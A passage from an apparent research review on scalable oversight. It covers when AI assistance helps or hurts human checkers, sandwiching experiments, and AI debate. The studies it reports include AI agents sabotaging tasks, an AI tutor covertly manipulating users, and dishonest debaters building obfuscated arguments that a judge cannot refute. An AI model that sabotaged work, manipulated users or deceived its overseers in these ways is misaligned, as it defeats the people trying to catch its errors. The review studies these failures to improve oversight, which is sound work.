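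Time pressure should make expertise less useful, because an expert in a hurry has less chance to apply it, but the evidence for this is limited. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and pictures that hid more of the aircraft. In Qazi and colleagues' study, all the physicians had the same time limit, an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Neither study shows how much more wrong advice experts accept when only time is short.

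Experts may also be more likely to accept wrong advice if they see it before making their own judgement. The radiologists in the mammography study saw the suggested category alongside the image, and the Greek teachers saw the suggested mark before giving their own. Both groups often accepted wrong advice. The EduPanel experts had already scored the videos, and they rarely changed their scores when shown false ones. But these studies differ in many other ways, and in the skin diagnosis experiments, which did vary the order, final accuracy was almost the same either way.

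Answering first may also make people less willing to accept good advice. In EduPanel, when the AI's score was correct, the experts left their own ratings unchanged 83% of the time. Some of those ratings needed no change, but the experts were still off by an average of 0.73 points after seeing the AI's scores.

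## Which forms of AI help improve checking, and for whom

An overseer can copy an AI's verdict without understanding the question, but if the AI provides only quotations from sources, the overseer has to read them and work out what they imply. The quotations can also be useful when the verdict is wrong, since an assistant may find the right web pages but draw the wrong conclusion from them. In that case, hiding the verdict would remove the mistake and leave the overseer with the useful sources.

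### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested this in the fact-checking study that includes the strawberry example. They collected 1,918 sentences from a Gemini chatbot's answers to users. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online raters without it judged 75.1% correctly, and the majority vote of several raters on each sentence was correct 80.6% of the time.

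People could still add to the AI's checking. As the AI's confidence dropped, its accuracy fell faster than theirs, so the researchers could pick out sentences on which people did better. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences, on which the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either the AI or the raters achieved alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the method may work less well on new ones.

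They then showed different parts of the AI's output to different groups of about 70 raters each. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
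| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Of nine forms of help, only evidence, meaning quotations selected by the AI, significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. It helped where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where the AI was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose almost twice as much where the AI was right but fell by about 16 points where it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent this drop. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference to accuracy, even though raters who saw them spent the longest on each sentence. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's choice of what to quote.

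The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, showing everything would beat showing only evidence once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the sentences. But above about 76%, both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every verdict, so showing everything would be the best choice only between about 74% and 76%.

The researchers repeated the evidence-only experiment with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy across the whole set from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that two-point gain may reflect practice, because this round was open to people who had taken part in the earlier ones, while the 89.3% came from the first round.

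### What changed when raters improved

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave of experiments with the same pool of raters. By then, raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, about as often as earlier raters who had evidence (73.3% in the first evidence-only experiment and 75.1% in the repeat).

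Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest help, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with evidence, but only 88.9% with the fullest help.

This resembles the expertise reversal effect, but the researchers did not randomly assign practice, so other differences between the waves could explain the change. Weaker raters may have been less likely to return. Some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. In the third wave, people could join more than one experiment, so someone rating without help in one might already have learned from the assistant's quotations in another. That would raise unassisted accuracy and make the assistant look less useful.

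Returning raters may also have been more motivated. In a separate experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, and the advantage of seeing evidence shrank from 6 points to 3.5, which was no longer significant. But the bonus raised unassisted accuracy on the whole low-confidence set by only 1.6 points, compared with a rise of almost 7 points between the second and third waves. Motivation of this kind probably explains only part of the change.

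The same assistant became less useful to the raters once they had improved, whatever the cause of the improvement. The losses with the fullest help also fit the earlier point that people who start out more accurate have fewer errors for advice to correct and more right answers for it to change to wrong ones. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore choose a design that makes the same raters less accurate a few months later.

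### When the AI's confidence does not reveal its errors

Routing by confidence works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong and people do better than it does on those items. Neither condition held reliably when Xu and colleagues compared people with GPT-5-mini across several kinds of task. Routing added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, far too little for their study to distinguish from chance. The questions on which the AI was least confident were also hard for people. The AI was right on these 37.7% of the time, while individual people without help were right only 28.4% of the time.

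The AI's confidence scores were least informative on the deception tasks, in which people and the AI read a transcript and judged whether an AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% of the time if the scores are useless and 100% if they are perfect. The figure was about 80% on the benchmark as a whole but about 50% on deception.

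Recalibrating the scores can't solve this problem. If an AI is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a researcher can relabel those scores as 70%. But if its right and wrong answers have the same scores, relabelling them won't separate the two. On one set of transcripts, in which AI agents sometimes sabotaged their work, GPT-5-mini was right only 59.4% of the time but its confidence stayed high, so a routing system would have kept many of its mistakes away from human reviewers.

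Routing by the type of problem might work better. In another set of transcripts, an AI tutor was sometimes secretly trying to make a user do something unsafe. People judged these transcripts slightly more accurately than GPT-5-mini (83.3% against 81.7%). They tended to catch social manipulation, such as a tutor coaxing the user into finding a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini tended to catch technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern only when they examined the disagreements afterwards, so a new experiment would need to test whether it can guide routing.

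### Showing the AI's two most likely answers

An assistant can also offer alternatives instead of a single verdict, which might encourage people to compare them. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least certain about, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came where the AI was right.

People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time, presumably because the AI's second choice was sometimes correct, and those who rejected it were right 28.9% of the time.

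The 61% is a poor result for oversight, but most of it probably isn't over-reliance in the strict sense, because few people had a right answer to give up. Without help, they had answered only 19.3% of those questions correctly. With the suggestions, they answered 24.6% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. The suggestions did little harm on average, but they barely helped people catch the AI's errors.

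Results on individual questions were more mixed. The suggestions corrected the majority answer on 24 of 191 questions and changed it from right to wrong on 15. They seemed most useful when they told people what to look for in a long text. They did more harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, which a careful person could solve alone but might accept the AI's answer to save effort. People also seemed to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

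### Dividing a question into parts

Xu and colleagues also tried *subtask delegation*. GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, each question was divided into about nine smaller ones, and people had to answer about two of them.

This might suit a novice, who may be able to look up a single fact but not know how to approach the whole problem. Results on factual questions that required several lookups gave some support for the idea. Majority-vote accuracy was 45% for people without help and 55% with delegation, while the AI alone scored 30%. People answered almost half the parts of these questions, so they probably contributed to the improvement. But there were only 20 such questions, so the gain over unassisted people was just two more right answers.

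Accuracy on reading comprehension rose more, from 37.5% for people alone to 62.5% with AI help, but this gain is weaker evidence about human checking. The AI passed almost no parts of those questions to people and also scored 62.5% on its own, so the gain came from the AI's work.

Delegation failed on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on 12 graduate-level science questions. The final answer was wrong on all 17 questions about deception, most of which the AI alone had answered correctly. One transcript showed an AI tutor discussing gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten questions about topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Across all the tasks, majority-vote accuracy was 29.5% with delegation, compared with 35.2% for people without help.

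The gardening example shows a risk of letting an AI organise the check. Participants could see the original question, but the AI wrote the final answer from the parts it had chosen. Even a perfect answer about groundcover plants would not have revealed the link.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts people before they can simply accept an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

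On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI help found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once were right only 8% of the time. With forcing, people were right 27% of the time, so forcing recovered just under half of the accuracy people lost by using the AI.

Overall accuracy was nearly the same with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). These figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, which offset most of the benefit when it was wrong. This may be a good trade if missed errors do serious harm. Forcing works by making people use their own knowledge, so an overseer with no relevant knowledge could wait 30 seconds and still have no reason to doubt the AI.

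The benefit varied with people's *need for cognition*, a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both high and low scorers find the right ingredient. On the complete task, which also required the best substitute, only high scorers improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which could be a problem for people who have to use them all day.

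The kind of thinking people are asked to do when checking an AI's work also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Over-reliance fell most when participants had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, and this did not increase their mental load. Another group had to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed, which participants thought was more helpful but which reduced over-reliance less. The researchers warn that combining the two exercises may be ineffective or even harmful.

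*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The 373 participants were assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

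The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on large mazes, because tracing it was much easier than solving the maze, but not on small or medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were harder to check and worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

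These results suggest a simple rule. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the chance that a check finds and corrects an error, and *v* the value of a right answer. If a check costs *c*, it is worthwhile only if

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × *v*

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents. A check that corrects every error is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a novice's check corrects only 30% of errors, it is worth up to 3 cents, and it probably takes the novice longer. It may therefore be reasonable for a novice to skip the check, even if the person relying on the result would want it done.

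The mazes required no specialised knowledge, and anyone who traced the path could see it cross a wall, but the error in a false factual claim may be harder to see. Extra effort helps only if the person can use it to find the error, which could explain why the bonus in Jain and colleagues' experiment failed to reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The payments also differed, since the maze bonus rewarded each right answer, while the fact-checking bonus required 80% accuracy.

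In a more recent fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 non-experts an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two source passages that they could open with one click. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Participants most often named the passages as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong.

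*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three opened none. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on an AI's source links only 22% to 28% of the time. Keeping the passages on the same page may explain the higher rate, although the tasks also differed.

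Participants used the passages less when they had an explanation, but still turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Those who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence. An explanation may therefore draw the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict away from the evidence. However, the experiment did not vary trust, and participants may have opened passages without understanding them.

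### Matching the help to the overseer

For novices, the best-supported form of help is a short selection of evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this on single factual sentences that the AI was uncertain about, using quotations that were mostly only a few sentences long. Extending their result to novices in a technical field is an inference. Someone who cannot read a chemical structure will gain little from seeing the right one, even if it is easy to find.

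In such a field, a reliable AI's verdict might raise a novice's accuracy more than evidence would, because the novice could copy the verdict. That may be enough if the only aim is to get more answers right. But if the novice's job is to catch the AI's errors, copying its verdict does not help them do it, and the organisation would do better to find someone who can interpret the evidence.

Practised raters may need no help, or only evidence they can consult when they want. The third wave of Jain and colleagues' experiments supports leaving out the verdict and confidence score for these raters, but it is one study of one task, and it didn't randomly assign who got practice. Offering evidence on request is an extrapolation from it. The raters had practised fact-checking in general, so the results don't show how much help a person needs after years of work in a particular subject.

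There is very little direct evidence about specialists. Xu and colleagues used only lay participants and caution that experts might get very different results, particularly on the hardest science questions. In *Can Less Be More?* (2025), de Vries, Franke and Schrills compared 11 doctors with 10 medical students on forearm fractures in children. One system recommended a single diagnosis and treatment and explained why. The other let users test their own ideas and gave feedback. When the AI was wrong, the students seemed to do worse with the second system, while the doctors did not. With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

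It seems reasonable to let specialists reach their own judgement first and then show them evidence they may not have considered, especially evidence against their view. Cognitive forcing relies on knowledge that specialists have, and they can tell when a quotation leaves out something important. But the evidence for this design comes mainly from studies of non-specialists. A direct test would give specialists and novices the same AI outputs, randomly assign the form of help, and separately measure how often they catch errors and how often they raise false alarms.

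## Whether non-experts with an AI assistant can match experts

Most experiments on AI assistance measure whether it makes people more accurate. Scalable oversight requires more than improved accuracy, because non-experts would have to do a job that otherwise takes an expert. Sandwiching experiments are designed to test whether non-experts can do this with help from a model whose ability on the task falls between theirs and that of experts.

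### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in 2021. Her example, as Bowman and colleagues retell it, is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training try to make it give only sound advice. They can question it, compare its answers to different prompts or train it further. They can't ask a clinician or consult the medical literature, because they are supposed to manage without expert knowledge.

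Once the non-experts believe that the model's advice is reliable, clinicians review it. They compare it with advice from a model trained under their careful supervision, which represents the best that human oversight could achieve. If the non-experts' model gives worse advice, the researchers change the method and try again.

A method succeeds only if non-experts get good advice from the model and have good reason to believe the advice is good. They need that reason because an overseer with no expert to consult has to decide alone when a model is ready to use. The long-term aim is a method that works the first time, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, so that overseers no longer need expert clinicians.

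### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The researchers hired ten people through a data-labelling company. Five answered multiple-choice questions from practice exams, ranging from high-school to professional level, and the other five answered questions about short stories. A story would take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Each person answered 100 questions with an Anthropic chatbot, then 100 different ones without it.

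| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The expert figure for exam questions is what the test's creators thought a committee of specialists would score. The figure for stories comes from people who had no time limit.

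People using the model did better than people or the model alone, a result called complementarity. But individual participants still scored about 15 points below the experts on exam questions and 17 points below them on stories. Combining participants' answers, with more weight given to confident ones, narrowed these gaps to 12 and 7.5 points, respectively.

Participants also could not reliably tell when they had succeeded. The group's combined confidence reached the top of the scale on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's roughly 22 errors were on these questions. Part of the reason may be that the researchers multiplied the participants' stated probabilities as if each person had reached an independent view, although they had all consulted the same model.

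Participants saw the right answer after each question, which couldn't happen if the model they were overseeing knew more than anyone available. This seems to have made little difference, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first half of the assisted questions and the second. The results also leave out one person from each group of five, which is a bigger concern. Without the model, these two people scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, better than the model's best results, so they didn't fit the role of non-expert. Leaving them out follows the logic of sandwiching, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes cases where the model's help does no good harder to observe.

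### How much people already knew

Participants thought cross-examining the model had helped them. They asked it for single facts before asking about the whole question, or asked about each answer option separately and looked for inconsistencies. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants sent more messages on exam questions they got wrong, with an average of 5.6 messages for wrong answers and 4.5 for right ones. In a replication, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. On the stories, the number of messages made no difference.

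Recchia and colleagues suggest that people achieved some of the gain on exam questions with a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The message counts can't prove this, because people probably send more messages about hard questions and also get them wrong more often.

A rough calculation does show that the simple strategy would have been enough. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, can tell which ones those are, and accepts the model's answer to all the others. If the model is right on a share *m* of those others, then

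accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

The exam questions had four options, and people alone scored 57.2%. If they guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 43% of the answers. The model, asked directly, also scored 57.2%. If it did equally well on the questions people didn't know, people who used its answer only for those questions would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% that people scored with the model. On the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, about 5 points below what people with the model actually scored.

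So the cross-examination may have added nothing on the exam questions, or it may have added something that the calculation doesn't show, since questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. On the stories, participants had a better way to check. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for it in the text, which required only the ability to read.

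### When the model knows everything the overseer knows

The simple strategy outperforms the deference baseline by the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, which is about 18% in the calculation for exam questions. With the same knowledge, these people could have added only about 2 points if the model had been right 95% of the time, and nothing if it had correctly answered every question they knew.

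Scalable oversight is meant for situations close to this last one. If an overseer has no knowledge that the model lacks, they can improve on its answers only by detecting errors without already knowing the correct answers. For example, they might notice that the model's answers are inconsistent, or find a source that contradicts them.

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can do this on subjects that most participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave 192 people recruited online four questions each, with two possible answers per question. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

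Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the model, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's initial answers. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. Their overall score implies that they gave a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the initial answer was right, so they introduced more errors than they removed.

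The 72 successes overstate how well people checked, because in only 40 of them did participants draw out contradictions or piece together the right answer from what the model told them. In another 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. The remaining 12 had other explanations, such as participants entering the opposite of the answer they meant. Questioning the model therefore caught about 21% of its errors. It would catch fewer if the model gave a consistent account of a wrong answer, whether because it was deceiving the overseer or because it was mistaken.

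Half the participants, chosen at random, also read the model's arguments for both answers before they began. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they did better than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong, and not measurably worse when it was right. This is the most encouraging result in the study, although the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Reading both arguments also made people less confident in the model's answer generally, with no clear sign that their confidence fell more when the answer was wrong. They may have become more sceptical without becoming much better at recognising errors.

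Recchia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's style of questioning on 72 new questions. Imitating one participant, whose conversations were unusually long, raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers think the longer conversations helped mainly by giving the model more steps to reconsider its answer, as prompts to reason step by step do. If so, a developer could get the same benefit without a human overseer.

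### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The participants in that study had nothing to check the model against. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The freelancers could use the internet but not chatbots. They first saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and the answers were right 75% of the time. About half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check.

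People were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% of the time with them. At 20 minutes a question, each participant would have spent 16 hours on research and been no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer unread.

Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right before they saw the AI's answer, after they saw it, and after their research. Research tended to make them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the study, which paid $15 for every right answer. Confidence rose more when the AI was right, so the research had some value, but it didn't lead people to reject enough wrong answers.

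Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. An AI's answer contains many claims, and most of them can be true even if its conclusion is false. In one question, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed only in the word for crying. In its reasoning, GPT-4 also translated the opening words, "At the funeral, I", which were the same in both. Someone who looked those up would find the AI was right about them, but would be no closer to knowing which translation was better.

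One of GPT-4's suggestions for that question was to check the opening words. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert's research. Participants who received them became just as confident in wrong answers as participants who didn't, but less confident in right ones. So the suggestions didn't make up for participants not knowing where an error was likely to be.

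Another ten people did the research without AI and were also right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more, from 50% to about 90%, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Seeing an answer may have pulled people's scores towards the AI's own 75%, which would help those who are weak at research and hold back those who are strong. This is only a possibility, because the group without AI was very small and recruited separately. But the results do suggest that skill at research matters even in a subject the person has never studied.

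In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges more than showing them a leading model's answer and supporting reasons. Their own study tested simple methods on questions with only two possible answers, so more elaborate methods or other tasks could produce better results.

### When no expert can grade the experiment

In all these experiments, the researchers had an answer key they could trust more than the model. As models improve, fewer people can write one.

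Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. *Science* published the study in October. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

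Suppose researchers used this system in a sandwiching experiment, with lay people supervising it and these physicians grading the complex cases without an answer key. If the physicians' errors were independent of the system's, the physician would be right in only about one in ten of the cases where exactly one of them had the right diagnosis. A physician who marked down every diagnosis that differed from their own would mostly be marking down correct ones. Physicians might be better at judging diagnoses than at making them, but relying on that would mean assuming that checking is easier than producing, which the experiment is partly meant to test.

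Medicine may still have better graders, since the study compared the system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of the system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They pointed out that no single doctor could be expected to master such a wide range of cases, and asked whether a whole hospital's staff would be a fairer comparison. A panel with the right specialist for each case might well outperform the system, though it would cost much more to assemble.

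Sandwiching partly allows for this problem, since researchers plan to develop methods while experts can still grade them and then use those methods without experts. The plan works only if the results carry over to stronger models. Bowman and colleagues' results might not, if participants gained mainly by knowing things the model didn't. To find out, researchers would have to repeat an experiment with stronger models and harder questions and see whether people still improve on the model's answers.

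### Substitutes for an expert grader

Some questions have answers that become known later. Microsoft's researchers could score their system because the journal had published a final diagnosis for every case. Having the published diagnoses also made grading much easier. In the earlier version of the study, an AI grader compared each diagnosis with the published one, using scoring rules written by physicians. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the AI grader on only five. So people can grade a diagnosis they could not have made, provided they know the right one.

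Cases with known answers may differ from the ones an overseer will face. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, none of the journal's patients were healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. Published answers may also have been in a model's training data. To guard against this, the researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Some answers also come too late to be useful. For example, a model's behaviour might eventually show whether it has a hidden harmful objective, but only after it has caused harm.

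Researchers can also turn capable people into temporary non-experts by limiting their time or their access to information. Bowman and colleagues did this with the stories, since anyone with half an hour to read one could answer the questions without the model. This makes graders easy to find, because the same kind of person can grade the answers when given more time.

But results from hurried experts probably overstate what novices could do. Participants who had no time to read a story could still understand a quotation from it, whereas a lay person might not understand a passage from a surgical textbook. The method also fails when people given extra time still can't outperform the model. The 21 physicians in the earlier Microsoft study had as long as they wanted for each case, though no search engines or reference works. They averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%.

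Researchers who plant errors, such as the altered scores for teaching videos, do not need a grader who is better than the model. They only need to know that the change is an error. For example, a pharmacist could multiply a dose by ten in a treatment plan they could not have written.

This measures how often overseers catch errors that people know how to plant, which may be easier to spot than a strong model's own mistakes. A dose changed by hand may clash with the rest of a treatment plan, while a model that has misunderstood the disease may produce a plan that is wrong but consistent. Asking a model to argue for a wrong answer partly avoids this problem, but Recchia and colleagues note that a model may not do so effectively, especially if its training rewarded truthful answers.

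Planted errors are also less useful for measuring false alarms. An overseer who objects to a part of the plan that nobody changed may be wrong or may have found a real mistake. Telling the difference requires someone who can judge the original plan, and planted errors were supposed to make that person unnecessary.

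## Whether debate and written critiques can stand in for expertise

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study often confirmed only the true parts of an AI's answer. A second AI could have pointed them to the false part by debating the first or by writing a critique of its answer.

### How an opponent is supposed to help

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

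"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. The first AI suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali. The person prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first AI then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The person had forgotten this and now prefers Alaska. The second AI replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI has nothing more to say that it expects would change the person's mind.

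The debate follows a single line of argument to a fact the person can check, so the person never has to compare everything about Alaska with everything about Bali. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but if two strong players continue the game from that move, the beginner can count the score at the end.

An opponent can save the judge most of the work of checking an answer. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge has no time to count them. The AI must also state how many there are in the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong, and the opponent says which. They split that half in the same way and continue until, after about 30 splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that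 the counts add up and whether that number is prime.

In general, let *H* be a check that the judge can carry out on a question *q*. A statement *x* deserves to win if it survives every possible objection *y*, which mathematicians write as

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Each further round of debate adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough rounds and debaters who play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding the best moves in many board games. With only one debater, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes.

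### Where the judge still needs to know the subject

Unlike the debates about passports and primes, a technical debate may not end in something the judge can check. An example would be two AI systems debating the work of the AI agent that built a model to predict which employees would leave a company.

The first AI says that the model's predictions are right more than 90% of the time. The second replies that this figure means nothing, because the agent defined "leaving" by long hours and few contacts, then used the same variables to predict it. A novice could compare the lists of variables and confirm that they overlap. But the first AI answers that any useful predictor must overlap with the outcome, or it couldn't predict anything. To reject that reply, the novice has to know the difference between a variable that is related to an outcome and one that defines it. The second AI can explain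 the difference, but the novice still has to decide which AI is right about statistics.

In the earlier model of how people notice errors, an expert caught 65% of errors and a novice 3%. If a debate opponent always pointed to the real flaw, both would suspect every error. The expert's catch rate would rise to 81%, but the novice's only to 15%, because the novice can confirm just 30% of errors and overrules the AI in half of those cases. If the opponent also explained the flaw well enough for the novice to confirm 90% of errors, the novice would catch 45%. How much a debate helps novices therefore depends heavily on whether it makes errors easier to confirm.

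Irving and colleagues consider a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One AI names the first faulty step, and the debate continues until the two AIs disagree only about whether one statement follows from three others. A judge who doesn't know what a "forgetful functor" is might still be able to check the logic. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this will leave readers uneasy. People may be bad at checking logic that contains unfamiliar words, and some expert reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to simple steps.

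### Arguments in which nobody can find the false step

Debate also depends on the opponent being able to find the flaw in an argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described trials in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evading questions or using ambiguous words, but found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that contains a fatal error neither debater can locate.

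Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. A mathematical test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number *X* and claims both that RSA-2048 has no factor smaller than *X* and that it has none larger. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who could always do so would be able to find the factors.

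Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, but the physics debates produced others that were harder to recognise. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They defend that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. Eventually they have assumed enough false claims to support the wrong answer, without knowing which ones are false.

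Suppose such an argument has 200 steps and one is false. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the argument looks just like an honest one. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument.

The difference between experts and lay people makes this problem worse. An expert who has seen hundreds of similar problems may be justifiably confident that a conclusion is wrong, but a lay judge can't check that experience. The expert has to convince the judge with a much longer argument from simpler principles, which may look nothing like the reasoning that led to the expert's view. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can be justifiably confident far more often than they can write an argument a lay person can verify. A judge who knew the field might accept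 the expert's experience in place of the longer argument, or at least know when to distrust it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe *prover-estimator debate*, a later design meant to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments. That work is theoretical and does not test whether human judges could use the design.

### Judges who could not read the source text

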